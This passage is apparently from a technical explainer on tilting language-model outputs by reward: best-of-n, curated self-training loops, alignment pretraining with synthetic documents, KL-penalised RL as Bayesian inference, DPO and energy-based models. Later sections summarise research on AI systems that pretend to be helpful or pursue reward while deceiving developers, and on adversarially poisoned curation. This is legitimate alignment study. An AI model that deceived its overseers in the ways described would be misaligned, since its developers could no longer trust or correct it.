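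*Beyond Human Data* (2023) trains models on their own reward-selected samples for mathematics and code problems. It describes a remaining gap between the trained model and pass@K, the chance that at least one of K samples is correct. If the model exactly fit the distribution of samples that pass a yes-or-no filter, all its samples would be correct on the training problems that the base model can solve, and there would be no gap on those problems. The gap therefore reflects imperfect fitting and imperfect generalisation to new problems.

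If the threshold rises as the model improves, the effect of filtering builds up over repeated rounds. Keeping the best tenth of the samples in each round leaves the best hundredth of the base model's distribution after two rounds and the best thousandth after three.

### Best-of-n as a tilt on reward rank

Best-of-n draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. It uses only the order of the rewards, so its distribution depends on each text's rank. Let u(x) be the share of the base model's samples whose reward is no higher than that of x. The best of n samples has a rank of at most u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating uⁿ gives n · uⁿ⁻¹, so when there are no ties and each text is rare, the distribution is

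best-of-n(x) ≈ π0(x) · n · u(x)ⁿ⁻¹.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out that the best-of-n distribution is a tilted target, with log u(x) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). When individual texts are not rare, a correction factor between 1 and n replaces the factor n.

With n = 4, the worst tenth of texts almost never appear, a text of median rank is half as likely as before, and the best texts are four times as likely. Best-of-n can't make any text more than n times as likely as before. As Sessa and colleagues note, the logarithm makes best-of-n much better at avoiding bad texts than at finding the best ones.

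The four texts show this for n = 2. The last column gives the exponential tilt (β = 1.31) with the same mean reward.

| Text | Base model | Reward | Best-of-2 | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.208 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.260 | 0.222 |
| D | 0.1 | 2 | 0.190 | 0.238 |
| Mean reward | 0.70 | | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| KL from the base, in nats | 0 | | 0.146 | 0.127 |

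Best-of-2 removes more of A and adds less of D than the exponential tilt, and moves 0.019 nats further from the base model for the same mean reward. The gap can be much larger when a few rare texts have very high rewards, because best-of-n treats a reward of 1,000 the same as one just above the next-highest in the sample. Ignoring how large the rewards are helps when their size is unreliable. Doubling every reward, or stretching the top of the scale, changes the exponential tilt but not best-of-n.

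Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers give this bound as the exact value. The formula follows from the approximation above, since the average of log u for the chosen text is −1/n. For best-of-2 on the four texts, it gives 0.193 nats, and the true value is 0.146. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same text twice among the n samples. It is much too high for prompts with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

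Many comparisons use the win rate, the chance that a text from the new model has a higher reward than one from the base model, with ties counting half. Without ties, the best-of-n win rate is n/(n + 1), because the n best-of-n samples and the one base-model sample are all equally likely to have the highest reward. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at a KL of 0.636 nats. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives formulas for the highest win rate possible at each KL, which is 80.4% at 0.636 nats. A filter that accepts any text above a reward threshold would win 73.5% of the time at the same KL. If it drew an average of four samples, the same number as best-of-4, it would accept the best quarter of texts and win 87.5% of the time, at a KL of 1.39 nats.

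*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n makes poor use of samples when the goal is expected reward, but is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the goal is win rate.

### Best-of-n on top of best-of-n

If a model learns the best-of-n distribution exactly, taking the best of m samples from that model is the same as taking the best of n · m samples from the base model. The first selection changes the probability that a sample's rank is at most u from u to uⁿ, and the second raises that to the power m, which gives uⁿᵐ. This holds even when texts have the same reward, as long as the sampler picks among tied samples at random. For the four texts, applying best-of-2 twice gives A a probability of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, the chance that four samples from the base model are all A.

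*RAFT* (2023) repeatedly trains a model on its highest-ranked samples, which can be read as learning from a series of best-of-n distributions. Five rounds of best-of-8 take only 40 samples per prompt, but with exact fitting they would reach the same distribution as best-of-32,768. Sessa and colleagues' method also compounds best-of-n rounds. It trains a model towards the best-of-2 distribution of a reference copy, then periodically replaces the copy with the newly trained model.

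This shortcut needs rewards that distinguish between imperfect texts. If a verifier accepts 1 text in 10,000 and gives every other text the same score, eight samples almost never include an accepted text, so the early rounds have no better sample to select. Even best-of-10,000 would return an accepted text only 63% of the time.

### When users do the selecting

Selection also happens without developers planning it. Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four images for each prompt, and the ones they choose to enlarge have ended up in a public training dataset. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each new model trains on samples chosen this way. It assumes that a user picks one of K samples with probability proportional to exp(r(x)). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model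 Alignment* (2025) analyses a similar rule, which includes the base model and ordinary best-of-n as special cases.

As K grows, one round of this selection approaches the exponential tilt at β = 1. Small values of K give a weaker tilt because the multiplier cannot exceed K. For the four texts, one round raises the mean reward from 0.70 to 0.88 with K = 2 and to 0.99 with K = 4, compared with 1.14 in the limit of large K. With large K, T rounds have the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at β = 1/T, even though the model is trained only on the selected samples, without their rewards.

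Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop continues on selected samples alone, the model converges to producing only the texts or images with the highest reward, in their original proportions. The average reward rises fastest when the samples differ most in reward and stops rising once they no longer differ.

Mixing original data into every round prevents the collapse. If half of each training set comes from a fixed reference distribution, every text keeps at least half of its reference probability, so the forward KL from the reference to the model cannot exceed log 2. The result is a mixture of the reference and a tilted distribution rather than a pure tilt. The mean of exp(r(x)) still ends up higher than under the reference.

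That protection depends on honest selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With ordinary selection, the model produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred class. When attackers manipulated the choices, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, which adds the risk that the preferences themselves drift.

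### Sharpening

The reward can also come from the model itself. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening and study the case where the reward is the base model's log-probability for the whole response. The tilted target is then the power distribution, proportional to π0(x)^(1 + 1/β), and its probability concentrates on the most likely response as β approaches zero.

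Sharpening adds no information, since every score comes from the model itself. It can still help because scoring a response is easy, while finding the most likely one can be computationally intractable. In one test, a small model gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers to mathematics problems than to its incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 samples was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. But if a model's most likely answer is wrong, sharpening makes the error more frequent.

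The number of samples needed again depends on how often the base model produces the right text. Huang and colleagues measure this by the average over prompts of 1/π0(y*), where y* is the most likely response. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this average. Fine-tuning on best-of-n samples nearly matches that limit. Reinforcement learning that actively explores can avoid it, under extra assumptions about the model.

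Their analysis also shows that the tilt depends on the size of reward differences, while best-of-n depends only on their rank. Suppose the reward is log-probability and the two likeliest responses differ by 0.01. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the likelier one over the other by only about 1.1. Best-of-n picks the likelier one whenever both are among its samples.

### Adding new documents to the corpus

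A developer can also change a corpus by adding text written for the purpose. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the way a corpus describes AI systems affects how a model trained on it behaves. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- **Unfiltered:** The corpus stayed as it was.
- **Filtered:** A blocklist removed text about AI and about hostile non-human intelligences. It flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and the researchers filled the gap by resampling the remaining documents.
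- **Misalignment upsampled:** About 1% of the training text consisted of new documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- **Alignment upsampled:** About 1% consisted of new documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and similar sources, and generated synthetic documents about the same kinds of situation. They based another 1,503 questions on textbooks and generated no documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

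| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 6% |

The filtered corpus is an ordinary corpus tilt, since resampling the remaining documents has the same effect as rescaling their probabilities. The two upsampled corpora are not. Repeating existing documents would be a tilt, but these documents were new, and no tilt can raise a probability of zero. If s is the distribution of the synthetic documents and ε their share, the new corpus is the mixture

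(1 − ε) · p(x) + ε · s(x).

The KL divergence of this mixture from the original corpus is infinite, because the mixture contains texts that the corpus lacks. In the other direction it is at most −log(1 − ε), or about 0.01 nats for ε = 1%. A model can therefore fit the new documents while predicting the original text almost as well as before.

One could instead treat the corpus as a sample from everything people might write, where such documents are rare but not absent. Raising their share from one in a million to one in a hundred would then take a reward advantage of about 9.2β. But that tilt would preserve the proportions in which people write these documents, whereas the synthetic documents reflect the habits of the six language models that wrote them. Developers also plan the content of synthetic documents in advance. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a common procedure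 in which they start from one written specification, split it into facts or values, and generate many documents about each.

The mixture also suggests why synthetic documents can have a large effect when they are only 1% of the text. If passages about AI systems in high-stakes situations make up 0.01% of the original corpus, the synthetic documents supply 99% of such passages in the new corpus. The filter removes the bad examples but leaves the model to generalise from other text, which may be why it helped less than adding good examples.

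Some of the effect lasted through later training. After supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the alignment-upsampled model chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The misalignment-upsampled model also did better than the unfiltered one at this stage, which we would not expect if models simply copied their training data.

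The documents also worked when added late in base-model training. After the later training stages, the model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the documents had been added throughout base-model training, and 15.2% when a tenth as many had been added in the last 1% of it. Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These tests measure which of two written options a model picks, not what it does during a task. The researchers trained only one model per condition and did not use reinforcement learning in later training. The results show that new documents can change a model's stated choices, but not whether the effect would survive the longer post-training that current commercial models receive.

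## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Filtering, weighting and best-of-n select texts by reward, and training then imitates the selection. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the model in training writes the texts, receives a reward for each and adjusts its parameters directly, while the penalty holds it near the base model. If πθ is the model in training and θ its parameters, the objective to maximise is

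J(πθ) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(πθ||π0),

where E is the average over texts that πθ writes. Besides having the tilted target as its optimum, this objective measures how far any other model is from the target.

### From the objective to the reverse KL

The proof starts from the formula for the target and needs only algebra.

1. Take logarithms of π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z and solve for the reward: r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z.
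2. Write the objective as one average over the model's texts: J = E[r(x) − β log(πθ(x)/π0(x))].
3. Substitute the reward from step 1: J = E[β log Z + β log(π*(x)/π0(x)) − β log(πθ(x)/π0(x))].
4. π0 cancels between the two logarithms: J = β log Z − β · E[log(πθ(x)/π*(x))].
5. The remaining average is the reverse KL by definition: J = β log Z − β · KL(πθ||π*).

The derivation is exact. Since β log Z does not depend on the model, raising J is equivalent to lowering the reverse KL to the target. The table shows four models of the example texts at β = 1, where the highest possible J is log 2.498, or 0.916.

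| Model | Mean reward | KL from the base | Score J | Reverse KL to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted target | 1.136 | 0.220 | 0.916 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.216 |
| Filter that removes A | 1.167 | 0.511 | 0.656 | 0.260 |
| Always writes D | 2.000 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 1.218 |

A model that always writes D gets the highest possible reward, but its KL divergence from the base model is log 10, or 2.303 nats. It scores lower than the untrained base model and 1.218 below the best possible score. That 1.218 gap equals its reverse KL to the target.

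Z is usually unknown, so a score alone isn't enough to tell how close a model is to the target. Z cancels in the difference between two scores, and dividing that difference by β gives the difference between the two models' reverse KLs. With many prompts, the identity holds for each prompt with its own Z, and training minimises the average reverse KL over prompts. This average weights each prompt by how often it appears in training, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives more weight to prompts that are easy for the base model.

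During training, the quantity inside the average in step 2 acts as an adjusted reward, which Korbak and colleagues use to rewrite the objective as ordinary reward maximisation. At the start, the adjusted reward equals the plain reward, so D gets 2 and A gets 0. As D becomes more common, its adjusted reward falls. At the target, all four texts have an adjusted reward of 0.916, so subtracting the average leaves zero for each text and the model's update is zero.

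This adjusted reward changes with the model, as the distributional policy gradient's reward does, but here treating it as fixed still gives the correct gradient. Differentiating the reward would add −β times the average gradient of log πθ(x) under the model, which is zero because the model's probabilities always sum to one.

### Direct preference optimisation

Step 1 of the proof gives a formula for the reward in terms of the target. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, uses this formula to train a language model on human comparisons without using a separate reward model or sampling from the language model during training.

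A reward model predicts that people prefer text x to text y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))). If both texts respond to the same prompt, the term β log Z is the same for both and cancels in the difference:

r(x) − r(y) = β · [log(π*(x)/π0(x)) − log(π*(y)/π0(y))].

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained, πθ, and adjusts πθ until the predicted preferences fit the recorded ones. The model then serves as its own reward model, with reward β log(πθ(x)/π0(x)).

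For example, D's reward is one point higher than B's, so people should prefer D 73.1% of the time. At the start of training the model equals the base model, so both logarithms are zero and the prediction is 50%. To reach 73.1% at β = 1, the odds of D against B must grow by a factor of e, from 0.333 to 0.906, which are the odds in the tilted target. At β = 0.5 the same comparisons require a factor of e², which again gives the odds in the target.

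The tilted target is therefore DPO's optimum when people's choices follow this formula, the comparisons connect all the texts, and the model is flexible enough to fit them. Real datasets often have only one label per pair. If that label favours D, the best fit is a 100% preference for D, which no finite reward difference produces. The fit keeps improving as D's odds grow, so training raises them without limit unless something else stops it.

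DPO can also miss the target when the dataset leaves some responses out of its comparisons. Suppose the dataset compares only D with B. A model that gives D a probability of 0.0906, B a probability of 0.1 and the rest to A and C fits the comparisons as well as the target does, although D is rarer than in the base model. The DPO loss depends on ratios within the recorded pairs, so it is not the reverse KL plus a constant. DPO and the KL-penalised objective have the same ideal solution, but a model that can't reach it will approximate it differently under each.

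### The case against calling it reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues use the equivalence to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for training language models. They start from the claim that maximising reward alone leads to collapse, citing reports from translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation. They argue that better exploration would not help because the collapsed model is the one that maximises reward.

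Whether collapse is bad depends on the use. In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one. They reply that a full distribution lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, and that the most likely output is often poor, so methods that pool many samples do better. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a collapsed model produces the text with the highest reward, which may not be the most likely text.

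The KL penalty turns reward maximisation into Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution over hypotheses by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and rescales the product to give the posterior. Here the hypotheses are texts, the base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) serves as the likelihood, and the tilted target is the posterior. Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. It searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. In this case, the family is the set of distributions the network can represent.

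Statisticians call the objective J/β an evidence lower bound, because it never exceeds log Z, the logarithm of the average likelihood. Korbak and colleagues derive the bound from a general inequality. The five steps above also show that the gap between J/β and log Z is the reverse KL.

Their third premise is that choosing a target, which they call modelling, is separate from producing samples that match it, which they call inference. Suppose a trained model writes D every time. If the developer set β = 1, the target gives D a probability of only 30%, so training has failed to approximate the target. If the developer set β = 0.1, the target gives D 99.98%, so training has worked, and a developer who wanted variety chose the wrong target. More training could help only in the first case.

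The separation also lets a developer approximate the same target without training a new model, for example by rejection sampling or sequential Monte Carlo. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many drafts at once, copying promising ones and dropping the others. Both methods generate text slowly, but they let a developer inspect samples from a target before starting a training run.

The two problems occur together when a network cannot represent the target. In the comments on an Alignment Forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022), Sam Marks gives an example in which a model blends three components. One makes text both true and persuasive, one makes it only true, and one makes it only persuasive. Training can change only how much each component contributes, and the contributions add to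 one. The reward measures persuasiveness.

If the purely persuasive component scores highest, reinforcement learning puts all the weight on it, and the truth score falls to zero. Filtering the original model's output for persuasiveness would also raise truth, because the two are correlated in that output. Marks says that a small KL penalty would hardly change the reinforcement learning result, and he attributes the failure to the model's inability to represent the tilted target. The commenter paulfchristiano adds that, with a KL penalty, reinforcement learning and filtering can differ only if the model has such a limit. Marks doubts that the example explains much of what goes wrong in practice.

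Korbak and colleagues draw what they call a double dissociation from these premises. Reward maximisation fails without a divergence, while divergence minimisation succeeds without reinforcement learning, as in Generation with Distributional Control. They conclude that the KL-penalised objective succeeds because of the divergence. The procedure can correctly be called reinforcement learning only after the reward is adjusted, and the reinforcement learning view gives no reason for choosing that adjustment.

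The experiments support this less clearly than the argument suggests. In the GPT-2 comparison, PPO sometimes lost variety despite its KL penalty, so including a divergence in the objective was not enough to preserve it. If better tuning would have prevented the loss, part of the success is due to the optimiser. The argument does show that divergence minimisation covers more methods than reinforcement learning, since forward KL averages over texts from the target and therefore isn't an expected reward under the model. This makes reinforcement learning a narrower description of KL-penalised training, but not a wrong one.

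Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that, during training from human feedback, the expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the base model. Korbak and colleagues also say their view leaves this unexplained, but the tilted target may account for it. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ · √(2 · KL).

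Even the four example texts come close to this pattern, with a gain of 0.93 times the square root of the KL at both β = 1 and β = 0.5. However, the calculation describes finished models at different temperatures, so it explains the curve within a single training run only if the model passes near the milder targets during training.

### Is the reward evidence?

Korbak and colleagues define the evidence as the event that a text is optimal, and set its likelihood to exp(r(x)). A likelihood of this kind is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so their appendix sets β = 1 and assumes that rewards are never positive. The example texts break the assumption about rewards, since D's multiplier is 7.389.

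Subtracting the highest reward from every text's reward removes the problem without changing the target. At β = 1 the multipliers become 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and C, and 1 for D. Rejection sampling keeps each text with these probabilities, and the texts it keeps are distributed according to the posterior. But the multipliers are now relative to the best text and no longer give the chance that a text is acceptable. Adding a text with a reward of 20 would lower D's multiplier from 1 to e⁻¹⁸, even though D's own reward had not changed.

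In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest having a person estimate the probability that a text has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, the tilt is then exactly Bayes' rule, with the person's estimate as the likelihood. Using the probability itself as the reward gives a different result. If a classifier gives a text a 90% chance of being toxic, a reward of minus that probability multiplies the text's weight by e⁻⁰·⁹, or 0.41, while a reward equal to the logarithm of the chance that it is not toxic multiplies it by 0.1. Where such estimates aren't available, Hubinger and colleagues recommend at least a bounded reward. If rewards span a range of R points, no text's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(R/β).

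When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the exponential of the difference between two texts' scores is the odds that a person prefers the first to the second. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the base model's odds of the first text over the second by these preference odds. The scores are evidence about what people choose, so they support conclusions about truth or safety only to the extent that people choose true or safe texts.

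In a related dispute in the comments on Buck's post, davidad accepts that choosing the model closest to the base model among those that always exceed a reward threshold would be Bayesian conditioning. He objects that in practice developers maximise a weighted sum of reward and KL penalty. He also suspects that the Bayesian argument requires first turning the reward into a probability distribution, which would be hard to compute. LawrenceC replies that maximising the weighted sum is also a Bayesian update, with exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and that nobody has to compute the distribution because optimising the sum has the same effect.

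The five-step proof supports LawrenceC on both points, but the two procedures correspond to updating on different evidence. The threshold corresponds to learning that the reward is at least t, and the weighted sum to learning that a text passed a random test that higher-reward texts are more likely to pass.

### What the temperature measures

If exp(r(x)) is a true likelihood, dividing the reward by β raises that likelihood to the power 1/β. A temperature of β = 0.1 therefore treats one judgement as ten independent judgements that agree. A text with a 90% chance of being acceptable gets a multiplier of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and one with a 50% chance gets about 0.001. Counting a single classifier's output ten times adds no information, so the result is overconfident. The calculation would be right if the judgements came from ten unrelated judges.

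A temperature above 1 instead gives the evidence less weight. This could be reasonable when the reward has large errors, but the Bayesian view doesn't determine how much less weight to give. When the reward comes from a rule or a reward model whose scale is arbitrary, even β = 1 has no special meaning. Hubinger and colleagues describe the penalty as setting the strength of the update, with no penalty corresponding to an update on absolute truth. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings. In practice, β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence, and a developer chooses it by looking at the resulting models.

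### Chance events in an agent's environment

So far the model has produced all the text itself. An agent also receives text from its environment, such as search results or program output, and some of that text depends on chance. The reward then applies to the whole episode, meaning the model's actions and the environment's responses.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with even chances of 3 and −3. The base model picks each half the time, and β = 1. Tilting whole episodes multiplies the winning gamble's weight by e³, or 20.1. In the tilted distribution, 79% of episodes contain the gamble, and it wins in 99.8% of those. A model can choose the gamble 79% of the time, but it can't change the odds, so the gamble's average reward is still 0. The model's mean reward would be 0.21, less than half the base model's 0.5.

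Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids this. The environment responds the same way to the trained model and the base model, so its probabilities cancel and the penalty compares only the models' choices. The best reachable model weights each action by the exponential of its average reward, so it gambles 27% of the time and earns 0.73 on average. The identity still holds, with tilted episodes as the target, but no model can reach a reverse KL of zero because the target makes lucky outcomes more likely than the environment does, and a model can't change the environment's odds.

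Methods that are interchangeable for plain text therefore differ for agents. A developer who trains only on episodes with a reward of at least 2 gets a model that always gambles. The same can happen with decision transformers, which Hubinger and colleagues discuss as an alternative to reinforcement learning. These models learn to predict the reward before the output, and a user then asks for a high reward. In the example, asking for a reward of 3 produces the gamble.

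*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the popular inference approximation can perform poorly in very basic problems, because an agent has to weigh how its actions affect both its later rewards and what it later observes. For example, trying an unfamiliar tool once may be worthwhile just for the information. A small change to the framework restores provably good performance. The paper relates the corrected algorithm to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if it were real.

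A small KL also does not guarantee similar consequences. The LessWrong discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* points out that limiting the change in an agent's action probabilities is different from limiting the change in outcomes. If training raises the chance of a destructive command from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL for that decision is only 0.08 nats, even though the command has become 10,000 times as likely.

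### Objections to the Bayesian view

Korbak also published the argument as a forum post, and some Alignment Forum readers disagreed with it. One objected that a good decision-maker should often be deterministic, because the best action is not random, so a model should produce whatever looks best given its beliefs. Another said that spreading probability over outcomes is right for forecasting the weather, but that it is better to give the exact answer when finding the shortest path through a maze.

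One reply was that feedback may never be good enough to reward telling the truth on complex questions, so staying close to existing text guards against exploiting mistakes in the feedback. Another was that the answer depends on whether developers want a decision-maker or a model of human knowledge that answers questions. For a model of human knowledge, closeness to human text has value in itself. The objection does limit the first premise, because when a task has one right answer, collapse onto that answer is success and the KL penalty needs another justification.

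The reader who objected to randomness also argued that diversity belongs in the reward. If someone wants ten different attempts at a problem, each attempt is less useful the more it resembles the earlier ones. A reward that includes this would produce variety more directly than staying close to web text does.

Suppose, for example, that exactly one of two methods solves a problem, and the first method is the right one 70% of the time. A model that always tries the first method succeeds 70% of the time, however many attempts it makes. With two independent attempts, the best strategy is to choose the first method with 70% probability on each attempt, which succeeds 79% of the time. A model with memory of its first attempt can switch methods on the second and always succeed. Randomness helps only when the model lacks this memory, and the best amount of randomness depends on the number of attempts,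 which the base model has no information about.

In reply, a participant suggested that web text may already be roughly aligned with human preferences and need only small corrections. In that case, a reward model has to be reliable only on text similar to what people write, and a Bayesian should not trust it blindly. This is a good argument for having a prior, but it defends the penalty as protection against a faulty reward, whereas the paper argued that the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward.

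The most practical objection was that PPO works without an explicit KL penalty because it already limits each update. One commenter expected that, when training changes the model only a little, any method that raises reward while controlling the amount of change would work. The reply was that clipping updates and stopping early are implicit KL penalties, so training with them still amounts to updating a prior.

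Suppose each update exactly maximises the reward minus η times the KL from the previous version of the model. The tilts accumulate as in repeated reward weighting, so T updates give the tilted target with β = η/T. With η = 50, the model reaches the β = 1 target after 50 updates and the β = 0.1 target after 500. With only this per-step penalty, the temperature therefore depends on when training stops, and training that never stops ends in collapse. An explicit penalty on the KL from the original model keeps the target fixed however long training continues. Real PPO steps aren't exact, so the relation β = η/T is only approximate in practice.

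Gao and colleagues found that an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL but did not raise the true reward. From this result, Hubinger and colleagues infer that explicit and implicit penalties may differ little in practice, although they doubt that the formal result covers the implicit kind.

Practice has since moved further from the formula. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, before reasoning models began using tools, developers who trained them with verifiers often dropped the KL penalty to help learning. Penalties are returning with large-scale tool use, but they limit drift from the distribution that produced the training samples, not from a fixed reference model. For such training, the tilted distribution based on the original base model at most describes the final model.

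### Feedback as conditioning a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues care about the Bayesian reading because of what it would imply for safety. They start from the idea that a pretrained language model predicts text by modelling the world that produced it. A prompt conditions this predictor on certain words appearing. Feedback could condition it on indirect descriptions, such as "the text satisfies these criteria". Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis holds that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor of this kind, conditioned on an event that earns high reward. They worry that training could instead produce an agent that pursues high reward and may deceive its developers.

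They cite the result of Korbak and colleagues as support. If it holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. Some rewards also correspond directly to events. For example, they say that maximising a reward of 1 when a camera frame contains a cat and 0 otherwise is equivalent to conditioning on the frame containing a cat.

The equivalence holds only in the limit of a small but non-zero penalty, because without a penalty, showing the same cat forever maximises the reward equally well. At a finite temperature the update is partial. If 1% of frames contain a cat, the tilted target has cats in 2.7% of frames at β = 1 and in 99.6% at β = 0.1.

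Other rewards are harder to translate. Training for helpfulness might condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI", but also on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both produce text that people rate highly. In an exact Bayesian update, these two explanations keep their prior odds if their texts get the same rewards, no matter how much feedback there is. Suppose the base model gives the sincere AI nine times the weight of the pretender. If the pretender's texts all score 0.1 points higher, a temperature of 0.01 multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, making it about 2,400 times as likely as the sincere AI. A weak penalty can thus turn a slight bias in the ratings into near certainty about the wrong explanation.

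Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. First, a model that predicts people must contain some machinery for predicting how they pursue goals, and training might cut away everything else and use that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Second, a complicated condition may be harder for a network to encode than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. They suggest mixing ordinary pretraining into the feedback training, or penalising KL, so that the model must still be able to predict text in general.

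Models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one successful kind of response and neglect others that are equally good, which departs from the Bayesian limit. One cause is that reverse KL only weakly penalizes a model for missing parts of its target.

The equivalence proof can't settle the dispute about agents and predictors because it concerns the probabilities of outputs, not the computation that produces them. Two networks with the same probabilities on every training prompt get the same score, but they could still behave differently on prompts that training never sampled. The tilted target also assigns probabilities on those prompts, but the objective does not penalise departures from them.

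## Energy-based models that write the target down explicitly

Most of the methods so far end with one trained network that is supposed to produce texts in the target's proportions, and the network may fit the target badly. A developer can avoid the fitting step by leaving the base model unchanged and storing the reward in a second network. A residual energy-based model does this. It gives a text x the probability

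p(x) = π0(x) · exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where the energy E(x) is a single number that the second network computes from the whole text. Following a convention from physics, low energy means high probability. The formula is the tilted target with −E(x) in place of r(x)/β. The model is called residual because E only has to correct what the base model gets wrong.

The product represents the target exactly, apart from the normalizing constant Z, so the relative odds of any two texts are correct. A hard filter gives rejected texts a probability of zero, which fine-tuning can't do because a language model's final layer gives every token some probability. The energy network can also read a finished text in both directions, as BERT does, whereas a left-to-right model has to predict each token from the earlier ones alone.

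However, the developer can no longer sample with little compute or calculate exact probabilities. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) used 40-token continuations and a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens, so Z for each prompt is a sum over about 10¹⁸⁸ texts.

### Learning the energy with a classifier

Ordinary maximum likelihood training would lower the energy of human texts and raise the energy of the product's samples, which take a lot of computation to draw. Deng and colleagues instead used noise-contrastive estimation (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010), which trains a classifier to tell human continuations from the base model's continuations of the same prompts. The classifier's probability that a text x is human is 1/(1 + exp(E(x))).

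If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible answer is p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + π0(x)). Setting the two expressions equal gives

−E(x) = log(p_human(x)/π0(x)).

Multiplying π0 by exp(−E) then gives p_human exactly, and Z is 1. The example here uses the four texts in their usual corpus proportions and the imperfect model of them from the section on tilting the model's own samples.

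| Text | Corpus | Base model | Chance that the text is human | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 47.1% | −0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.32 | 48.4% | −0.06 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.21 | 48.8% | −0.05 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 | 83.3% | 1.61 |

The model generates D a fifth as often as it appears in the corpus, so a copy of D is probably human-written, and the energy term multiplies D's probability by five. Reinforcement learning with −E as the reward and a KL penalty at β = 1 would have the corpus distribution as its optimum. This result assumes unlimited data, a flexible enough network and a base model that gives every human text some probability.

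An energy can also be learned from preferences, as −r(x)/β, where r is a reward model. If the base model matched the corpus perfectly, the classifier's energy would be zero for every text and the product would equal the base model. A preference energy would still change the distribution, because people prefer some human texts to others. Comparisons also determine the reward only up to an additive constant, so Z need not be 1. The developer has to choose β, whereas β = 1 is the correct value for the classifier's energy.

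The classifier can separate human from machine text without learning much about human writing. Its loss treats the two kinds of text symmetrically, and machine text has simpler regularities, so the network tends to learn those. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues, 2020), a longer study by the same group, found that random strings of tokens got lower energies than real text, and that swapping neighbouring words in real text also lowered its energy. This does little harm to the product, because the base model gives garbled text a very low probability. If a developer maximised −E as a reward without a KL penalty, nothing would offset those low energies.

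### Weighting and resampling

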